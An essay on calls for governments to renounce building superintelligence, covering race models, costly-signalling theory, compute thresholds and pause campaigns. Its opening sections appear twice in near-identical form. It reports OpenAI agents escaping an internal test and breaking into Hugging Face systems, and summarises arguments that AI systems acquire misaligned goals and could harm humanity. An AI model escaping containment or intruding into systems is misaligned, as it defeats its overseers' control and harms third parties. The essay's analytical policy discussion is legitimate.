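# Calls for governments to renounce building superintelligence

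## What renouncing superintelligence means, and how rivals could read it

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A state renounces it by declaring that it will not build one and will not let anyone else build one on its territory. Since 2023, campaigners, scientists and some legislators have asked governments for commitments like this. Some want a stop of a few months, and others want a ban until scientists agree that the work is safe. No government had enacted such a ban by October 2026.

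Much of the argument concerns how foreign governments would interpret a promise to renounce superintelligence. If the United States made that promise, China's leaders would have to decide whether it was a sign of moderate aims, a mistake to exploit or a trick. American leaders would face the same question if China went first.

### What superintelligence is, and why companies want it

Definitions of superintelligence differ. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) counts only the domains that matter economically, and acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes superintelligence from artificial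 general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. It suggests that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

A state could renounce superintelligence but keep building AGI, and might then move quickly from AGI to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times faster than a human. Even if all the copies together sped up research only tenfold, they would make a decade of AI progress in a year. Writers call this feedback loop, in which AI systems design better AI systems, an intelligence explosion. Whether it would happen is open to dispute, as is whether superintelligence is possible.

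Several companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the public writings of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who all aim to build AI that outperforms humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 and put Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, in charge of it. In China, Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and investments of more than 53 billion dollars.

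People hope superintelligence will bring large gains in science, medicine and productivity. Rivalry is another motive for building it. A company that expects somebody to build superintelligence would rather be first, and it can present its speed as a service to the country. Zuckerberg, in an August 2026 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, stressed actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would not reassure a reader in Beijing.

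### Training compute and FLOP

A ban needs something that officials can measure, and the usual candidate is training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, without interruption, for 100 days would complete about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total. A training threshold is a FLOP count above which the law forbids a training run or requires approval for it. Compute is a decent measure because it tracks ability. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. Chips are also physical objects, so inspectors can count them. But a threshold measures only the compute used, and better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount.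 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also warns that outsiders can see large AI projects today because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, and that this could change, which would affect every proposal based on compute.

### Pauses, prohibitions and the question of who goes first

The calls to government differ in how long the stop would last. A pause is temporary, lasting for a fixed time or until safety rules exist. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause. A prohibition is a legal ban, and it may include a lifting condition, which must be met before the ban can end. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 would keep the ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A permanent prohibition has no lifting condition, although a later legislature could still repeal it.

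Rivals could read each form of renunciation differently. A pause leaves the laboratories, staff and chips in place, and a rival will notice that work could restart within days. If a ban can be lifted once a condition is met, its credibility depends on who decides that the condition has been met. If the renouncing state decides alone, a suspicious neighbour may expect it to declare a consensus on safety as soon as its own engineers are ready. A permanent ban gives up the most, so it is the hardest to fake and also the hardest to get through a parliament.

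A state must also choose whether to renounce superintelligence unilaterally, without any matching promise from rivals, or with a reciprocity condition, which requires other states to accept the same limits first or at the same time. The standard objection to unilateral renunciation is that rivals will win. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

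Roussel and colleagues examine that objection with a model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in the model and pausing carries none. Four quantities settle what each state should do:

- the gap in capability between the two;
- the size of the winner's advantage, from nothing to winner-takes-all;
- uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence;
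- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, where the value of winning safely equals 1.

The cost can exceed 1, since both states would suffer and the loss could include human extinction. If both states think the cost is very high, it is rational for both to pause, a case called Safe Harmony. If they think it is low and are closely matched, both race. The remaining cases matter more for a renunciation. In Trust, each state prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race but fears pausing alone, so a reciprocity condition would make a real difference. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is ahead and fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The American Enterprise Institute's worry matches Subversion, with the United States in the lead.

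I would not rely heavily on the numbers. The 15% is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues based on surveys that asked a variety of questions, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The useful result is that whether going first is foolish depends on how much the other government fears losing control, which an outsider cannot observe directly. The model also leaves out doubt about whether a declared pause is real, and most of the problems start with that doubt.

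## What renouncing superintelligence means, and how rivals could read it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A state renounces it by declaring that it will not build such a system and will not let anyone build one on its territory. Since 2023, campaigners, scientists and some legislators have asked governments to make this kind of commitment. Some want a pause of a few months, while others want a ban until scientists agree that the work is safe. No government had enacted such a ban by October 2026.

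Much of the argument concerns how foreign governments would interpret a promise not to build superintelligence. If the United States made one, China's leaders could take it as a sign of moderate aims, as a mistake to exploit or as a trick. American leaders would face the same problem if China went first.

### What superintelligence is, and why companies want it

Definitions of superintelligence differ in their details. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) counts only economically important domains and acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) separates superintelligence from artificial general intelligence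 (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. It suggests that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

A state that renounced superintelligence could still build AGI, and might then move from AGI to superintelligence quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times faster than a human. Even if the copies together sped up research only tenfold, a decade of AI progress would fit into a year. Writers use the term "intelligence explosion" for a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems. Experts disagree about whether one would happen, and nobody knows for certain that superintelligence is possible.

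Several companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the public writings of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as evidence that American developers aim to build AI that outperforms humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 and put Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, in charge of it. In China, Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment.

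The hoped-for gains are large and include faster science, new medicines and higher productivity. Rivalry is another motive. A company that expects somebody to build superintelligence would rather be first, and it can present its speed as a service to the nation. In an August 2026 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, Zuckerberg stressed actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would not reassure a reader in Beijing.

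### Training compute and FLOP

A ban needs something that officials can measure, and the usual candidate is training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, without interruption, for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total. A training threshold is a number of this sort, above which the law forbids a training run or requires approval for it. Compute is a decent measure because it tracks ability and because inspectors can count chips. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. But a threshold measures only what goes into a system, and better methods can get more ability from the same FLOP. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025)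 adds that outsiders can see large AI projects today because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, and that this could change.

### Pauses, prohibitions and who goes first

The calls to governments differ in how long the stop would last. A pause is temporary, lasting for a fixed time or until safety rules exist; the open letter of March 2023 asked for six months. A prohibition is a legal ban, which may include a lifting condition that must be met before the ban can end. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, for instance, calls for a ban that would stay in place until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A permanent prohibition has no lifting condition, although a later legislature could still repeal it.

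Rivals could read each form of renunciation differently. A pause leaves the laboratories, staff and chips in place, and a rival will notice that work could restart within days. Another form is a ban that can be lifted once a condition is met. If the renouncing state alone judges whether it has been met, a suspicious rival may expect that state to declare a consensus on safety as soon as its own engineers are ready. A permanent ban gives up the most and is probably the hardest to get through a parliament.

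States must also choose whether to renounce superintelligence unilaterally or only on a reciprocity condition, meaning that other states must accept the same limits first or at the same time. The standard objection to going first is that the other side will win. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

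Roussel and colleagues examine that objection with a model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in the model and pausing carries none. Four quantities settle what each state should do:

- the gap in capability between the two states;
- the size of the winner's advantage, from nothing to winner-takes-all;
- uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence;
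- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.

The loss can exceed 1, since both states would suffer and it could include human extinction. If both states estimate the loss as very high, pausing is rational for both, which Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony. If they estimate it as low and are nearly tied, both race, which they call Preemption. In Trust, each state prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race but fears pausing alone, so a reciprocity condition would help. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is well ahead and fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The American Enterprise Institute is in effect worried about Subversion, with the United States as the frontrunner.

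The exact figures deserve little weight because Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% from surveys that asked researchers a variety of questions, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. The model's structure is more useful. In the model, whether going first is foolish depends on how much the other government fears losing control, which outsiders cannot observe directly. The model also leaves out doubt about whether a declared pause is real.

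### Who can renounce for a state

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law, adopted its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* in 2006. Under these principles, a public declaration can bind the state that makes it if the state shows a will to be bound and speaks in clear and specific terms. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can make such a declaration by virtue of their office, while other officials can do so only in the fields for which the state has authorised them. The declaration creates no obligation for other states unless they clearly accept it, so a renunciation by the American president would leave China legally free to carry on.

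A legislature can also ban superintelligence by statute. This would bind companies on the state's territory, which a foreign minister's speech alone would not do, and in the United States companies are the ones able to build superintelligence. But a statute alone is not a commitment to other countries, and the next majority can repeal it.

Petitions do not bind governments. A bill from the opposition or a single backbencher is only a proposal until the legislature passes it, and in Washington the president must then sign it or Congress must override his veto. The American and British bills of September 2026 were both still proposals in early October. Foreign observers may miss these distinctions. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Such readers might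 also take a famous scientist's petition for government policy.

### Why a bid for superintelligence alarms rivals

Rivals would have a reason to welcome a renunciation because a national drive to build superintelligence would frighten them. *Superintelligence Strategy* is the best-known statement of this case. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

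Their argument starts from a world without a central authority, in which states watch one another's relative power. A state that alone had superintelligence could speed up all its military research at once. It might learn to find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that works, and the rival's nuclear deterrent would then be worth little. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a strategic monopoly. If the project's makers lost control, the rival would be in danger anyway. The rival's survival is therefore threatened whether the project succeeds or fails, which gives it strong reason to act before the project ends.

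Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to respond with escalating sabotage. Its spies would first steal a laboratory's messages. Insiders or hackers would then quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, the rival would launch open cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of data centres and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the buildings. Defence is hard because burying a large data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders could still betray it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers. They note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

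They mainly criticize a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. They argue that satellites would easily spot such a project and that China would not wait for it to finish. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion using the assumptions that motivate a race. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, they argue, a race raises the risk of war between great powers. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back and races only for fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

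Sabotage may well be less certain than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and that a strike on data centres would be extremely dangerous because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. They still think a government might run the risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that security at the leading projects would have to be tight enough to keep terrorists out but loose enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage them. Patell and Guest doubt that one country could gain such a complete advantage, but add that fear of it may be enough to start a war.

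If rivals believed a renunciation, they would no longer have a reason for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless reject a moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and because a treaty without verification would be "toothless". Their own account of spying slightly weakens the second objection, since a rival that can see a project well enough to sabotage it can also see whether it has stopped. But a rival cannot easily detect a project it has never heard of. Patell and Guest note that ruling out such projects might require outsiders to track large amounts of compute across the whole country.

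### Moderation, naivety or a ploy

On the moderate reading, the promise is sincere and the state gives up something by making it. The state could have tried to build superintelligence but has chosen not to, because it fears losing control or fears the war that a race could bring. Sacrifices would be evidence for this reading, such as a frontrunner halting its largest training runs, passing a law that restricts its richest companies, or letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. A state with no prospect of building superintelligence gives up almost nothing by renouncing it, so the same promise means less from a small country than from the United States or China.

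Naivety means that the speaker is sincere but the promise fails anyway. A rival may exploit it, as the laggard does in Subversion, or a successor may drop it. Patell and Guest call the second danger the type-shift problem. Theories of signalling treat a state's aims as fixed, but governments change, and people who come close to overwhelming power may change their minds about using it. An observer would suspect naivety if the renunciation included no way to verify it and no plan in case another country kept building, or if it depended on one party or a president near the end of a term. Heavy new investment in superintelligence by a rival would also suggest naivety.

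A government that calls for renunciation as a ploy may intend to build in secret while others stop. It may want to freeze its own lead, since a halt at today's level favors whoever is ahead. Or it may want propaganda, and offer terms it knows the other side must refuse. Signs of a ploy would include exemptions for classified projects, chip orders that continue after the pledge, and a training threshold that falls just above the government's own best system. Refusing inspection is also suspicious, though a government with honest aims might refuse to protect commercial secrets or military networks.

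More than one of these readings can fit the same government. A president may sincerely intend to keep the pledge while his defence ministry plans to keep a reserve programme and his party's campaign managers welcome the publicity.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Political scientists have worked on this problem since the Cold War. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal's meaning rests on convention, so a dishonest state can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is itself evidence, because observers believe the state could not easily fake it. Later writers describe costly signals, which are acts burdensome enough that a state with aggressive aims would avoid them but a state with moderate aims could still take them. Cheap talk is a statement that places no burden on the speaker, whatever its real aims.

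Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways in which a leader can make words expensive. Leaders sink costs when they pay at once, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they break their word, typically because voters at home would punish them. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that two separate questions lie behind this pair: when the state pays, and whether the bill depends on what it does next. Two yes-or-no questions give four combinations, and he named the missing ones instalment costs and reducible costs. Fearon and Quek mostly discuss threats. Applied to a renunciation, the four look like this:

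| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does the bill depend on keeping the promise? | Possible form in a renunciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Writing off the money spent on a half-built training cluster |
| Reducible | Now | Yes: the state recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Assets in escrow abroad, which the state forfeits if it cheats |
| Instalment | Later | No | Irrevocable payments for an international inspectorate |
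| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public vow for which voters and allies would hold leaders to account |

Real acts mix these kinds of cost. Quek's experiments on how people judge such signals found that sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs raised credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. This suggests that a government seeking credibility at low cost would do better with a recoverable deposit than with a symbolic gesture.

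Andrew Kydd applied the theory to reassurance instead of threats in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), using the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as his case. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure one another if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. If an aggressive state would take the same risks, taking them doesn't show that a state is trustworthy. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a later laboratory test of his model, found strong support for the direction of the effects, a weaker result than support for their size.

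Patell and Guest argue that powerful AI makes Kydd's condition very hard to meet. They study a different promise, in which the United States builds the technology and vows not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. An aggressive government would willingly accept sunk costs to be believed, since it has even more to gain than a moderate one from avoiding a preventive war. It could then wait and break the vow once nobody could punish it. Domestic voters might not mind if their government broke a promise to a foreign adversary.

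Renunciation does better here, at least in principle. A state that keeps its promise gives up superintelligence, which an aggressive state values more than a moderate one does. The aggressive state therefore sacrifices more, as Kydd's argument requires. But this works only if the rival can check. Without inspection, an aggressive state can make the same promise, build in secret and give up nothing, so the pledge again doesn't help the rival tell the two kinds of state apart.

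Some scholars think that cheap talk, meaning costless statements, has received too little credit. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models how such statements between adversaries can affect how states perceive one another's intentions. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel 2022) shows formally how a state can reassure others simply by keeping up a cooperative public story, apparently because hiding hostile aims is burdensome. For example, a government that had publicly renounced superintelligence would find it awkward to secretly recruit thousands of engineers to build it.

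The people judging a renunciation will also have different views of the country making it. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports survey experiments among Americans on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to change their beliefs after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signal pushed opinions further apart. If officials react as the public did, an American renunciation would persuade Chinese analysts who already thought the United States moderate and barely change the views of suspicious ones.

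### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the choice of signal can matter. Take an observer who gives 50% to "the rival is moderate" and 50% to "the rival is aggressive". The rival now makes a bare pledge to renounce superintelligence. The observer believes that moderate states make such pledges 90% of the time and aggressive states 80% of the time, because words are free. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new belief:

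(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

The pledge has moved the observer by three points. Now suppose that the rival pledges and also opens its data centres to inspection. Some moderate states would balk at that, so the observer expects it from 60% of them, but from only 5% of aggressive ones:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.3 / 0.325 ≈ 92%

All these inputs are illustrative; nobody has measured how often aggressive states accept inspection of their AI projects. The result depends on the observer's starting belief and on the ratio between the two rates, which is 9 to 8 for the bare pledge and 12 to 1 for the inspected one. If inspectors were easy to fool, aggressive states would accept inspection more often, and if 40% accepted instead of 5%, the belief would rise only to 60%. An observer who began at 10% would reach about 11% after the bare pledge and 57%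 after the inspected one, and even 57% would do little to reassure a defence ministry.

The calculation covers only whether the rival is sincere. If the observer, now 92% confident that the rival is moderate, also sees a 30% chance that a later government will drop the promise, its confidence that the rival is moderate and the promise will last is about 65%. Inspectors who stay in place could warn of a change of course but not prevent it.

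## The pause movement, from a six-month halt to an indefinite one

### Bill Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, asked in an April 2000 essay whether humanity should give up some technologies before anyone had built them (Wired, 2000). Joy expected computers to be powerful enough for human-level machine intelligence by about 2030. He worried most that engineered viruses, nanoscale machines or intelligent robots might copy themselves. He thought making them would require knowledge more than rare materials or a state laboratory.

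Joy rejected emigrating into space because it would abandon most people and might bring the danger along. He also rejected building a protective shield, such as an artificial immune system for the biosphere, because it could harm what it was meant to protect. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, or "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons alone and without preconditions. In his account, the US government saw that these weapons were hard to create but easy to copy, so an American programme would end up arming rogue states and terrorists. By that reasoning, a country gains from stopping even if its rivals continue. Part of this applies to AI, since a thief can copy a finished model as a file. But the example also depends on how the Soviet Union interpreted the American decision.

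Joy thought that verifying relinquishment would be difficult but possible. Nuclear weapons work had been fairly easy to tell apart from civilian work, but companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and inspectors would struggle wherever forbidden research looked like permitted research. He wanted new protection for trade secrets so that companies could accept inspection, and scientists willing to report violations even if they suffered for it. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one training a permitted model.

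Joy hoped first for a wider discussion, and he did not propose a bill or treaty to any government. One early reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), dismissed his thoughts on relinquishment as "unrealistic".

### The letter of March 2023

A week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

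Companies and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The rules had to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meeting that standard could easily take longer than six months, and the signatories did not say what should happen if it did. They also set no numerical threshold for "more powerful than GPT-4". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". The institute later suggested training compute as a proxy for power, and campaign groups settled on 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount they believe was used to train GPT-4.

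Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, who had incorporated xAI earlier that month. By August 2026 the institute's page showed 31,810. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did people who ran AI companies, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Some readers online suspected that people who were behind in the AI race were asking the leader to stop. That suspicion fits Musk better than Bengio or Russell, who had no competing chatbot to sell. A foreign ministry would have the same trouble judging motives in a coalition of governments, where some members fear the technology and others only want time to catch up.

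No government imposed a moratorium, and the leading companies kept building larger systems. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". OpenAI may therefore have kept to the letter's terms for a while because its schedule allowed it, and an outsider could not have distinguished that from a real pause. A year after the letter, the institute's Anthony Aguirre noted "vast investments in infrastructure to train ever-more giant AI systems". OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI did not themselves call for a slower pace until September 2026.

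### Yudkowsky's answer in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, had warned about superhuman AI for two decades, but he did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, written for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that six months would be better than nothing but thought the signatories were "asking for too little" to solve the problem. Getting from the first work on AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take half that long, or about 30 years.

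The extracts from the article in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contain these demands:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces;
- the closure of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI;
- a ceiling on training compute, which governments would lower as training methods improved;
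- tracking of every GPU sold;
- immediate agreements between countries to keep the work from moving abroad;
- readiness to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built one.

Yudkowsky also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war if that reduced the risk of large training runs.

He wrote that if the policy began in the United States, China would need to see that Washington was not seeking an advantage, and that diplomats should not frame anything as a conflict between national interests. The ban on military exceptions serves that purpose well, because an American government would have to give up its own military projects, which would make its intentions more credible.

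The airstrike clause works against the reassurance. A state that never joined the agreement would face bombing for building what it had every legal right to build. Its generals might take the threat as a sign that the call for restraint was a cover for keeping others weak, and hide their data centres or build faster. The press also focused on this part of the article. Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*.

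Readers of the forum post argued over whether this was a threat to outsiders. One objected that Yudkowsky was proposing attacks on countries "whether or not they sign up to the treaty", which goes beyond enforcing a treaty. Another replied that a country that openly flouted the Biological Weapons Convention without joining it would also expect retaliation, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come before force. A third pointed to Israel's strikes on a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. Someone answered that in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons, whereas China has them.

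A rough calculation shows why the two sides disagree. Suppose that an airstrike on a nuclear power's data centre has a 30% chance of starting a nuclear war, and that such a war would be half as bad as human extinction. Even a successful strike then reduces expected harm only if the data centre would otherwise have more than a 15% chance of causing extinction (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). Yudkowsky thinks that everyone will die if the work continues, so he sees the threat as self-defence. A government that puts the chance at 1% would see the strike as an attack on its industry, with safety as the excuse. These inputs are invented, but no plausible inputs would make the threat look the same to both sides.

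Later supporters have kept some of the military language. David Abecassis, who works on MIRI's draft treaty, calls its signatories a "defensive military coalition", a phrase that would reassure members more than non-members.

### What PauseAI and Stop AI ask of governments

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. PauseAI (2024) wanted a halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A system would count as more powerful if it met any of three tests: more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or abilities that its makers expect to exceed GPT-4's. The third test would cover developers with better methods, who could stay under both numerical limits.

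PauseAI proposed a treaty for all United Nations members and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. The agency would approve large training runs and the release of new models. Inspectors would track chips, monitor energy use and visit data centres. The proposal would not restrict narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in scans. A version revised in February 2025 (PauseAI, 2025) called for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems". The word "temporary" is hard to reconcile with the 2024 text, which accepts that safety may prove impossible and that governments should then never allow such training.

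Stop AI, an activist group formed in 2024, wants governments to permanently ban AI that is smarter than people. Its members believe that no experiment could show that such a system would stay safe, so they set no condition for lifting the ban. They want governments to destroy existing general-purpose models, starting with any that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and to disband the companies devoted to making them. The group also proposes a new American agency that would employ only people who believe that controlling superhuman AI is impossible. That rule would reassure a rival who feared the ban would end early, though no legislature is likely to adopt it.

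Stop AI's text proposes eventually lowering the limit to 10^12 FLOP. It compares that figure with the power of IBM's Watson computer, which confuses a total amount of arithmetic with a speed. A graphics card performing 10^13 operations a second would reach the limit in a tenth of a second, so the ban would cover nearly every neural network in use. The group would also ban AI-generated text, images, video and sound. In January 2026 Stop AI described its aim more narrowly, as a "permanent global ban" on superintelligence.

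The groups also differ in tactics. PauseAI lobbies politicians and holds marches. Stop AI prefers civil disobedience, like Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). An organiser wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that a sit-in at the company's gate that October would make a small group "a thorn in OpenAI's side". Police arrested several members at later blockades. In late 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Stop AI*, a leader of the group accused its co-founder Sam Kirchner of punching him. Kirchner then disappeared, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices for fear of violence, and the group expelled him.

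Other campaigners went on hunger strike in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter protested outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, while Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet protested outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped, a reciprocity condition applied to companies instead of states.

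PauseAI's protests grew slowly. In December 2025 its members demonstrated in Amsterdam to urge the Dutch government and the chip-equipment maker ASML to stop supplying companies that develop superintelligence, according to PauseAI. In February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Hundreds marched in London again after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of an internal test in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

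The news brought in more recruits than the marches had. After the break-in, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week, Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reported in October. They reached 681 in the week the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A newer British group, Pull The Plug, has about 300 members and disrupts industry events, including a London dinner at which an Nvidia executive was due to speak.

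These numbers are small beside the movement's ambitions. Stop AI relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that peaceful campaigns involving 3.5% of a population usually succeed. In the United States, that is about 12 million people. Chenoweth studied campaigns against governments, which have little in common with a campaign for a worldwide ban on a technology. Longterm Wiki lists no policy victories for PauseAI.

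### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a full case for a ban. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its conclusion, which they limit to superintelligence built with methods like today's. The argument has six steps:

1. Engineers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can read its future behaviour from those numbers.
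2. Training on hard tasks rewards systems that work around obstacles, so capable systems come to act as if they want things.
3. The goals they end up with will differ from the goals their makers intended. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people invented contraception and sweeteners without calories.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to keep people alive. It could use the energy and matter that people live on, and people might build a rival to it.
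5. It would win any conflict, much as a strong chess program beats a beginner who cannot foresee its moves.
6. Engineers can practise on weak systems, but their methods must work the first time on a system able to kill everyone.

If all six are right, it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, and a national ban helps only if it leads to a worldwide one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore propose restricting AI chips. As an example of how strict the rules might be, they suggest banning anyone from keeping more than eight of the best 2024 GPUs without international monitoring.

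The weakest step is from "the goals will differ" to "the goals will leave no room for people". The comparison with evolution supports the first claim better than the second. Evolution had no foresight and could not question its products or correct them halfway, whereas engineers can test a model, reward honesty directly, examine parts of its internals and withdraw it if it misbehaves. A system that turned out only roughly as intended might still care enough about people to spare them, which would require little sacrifice.

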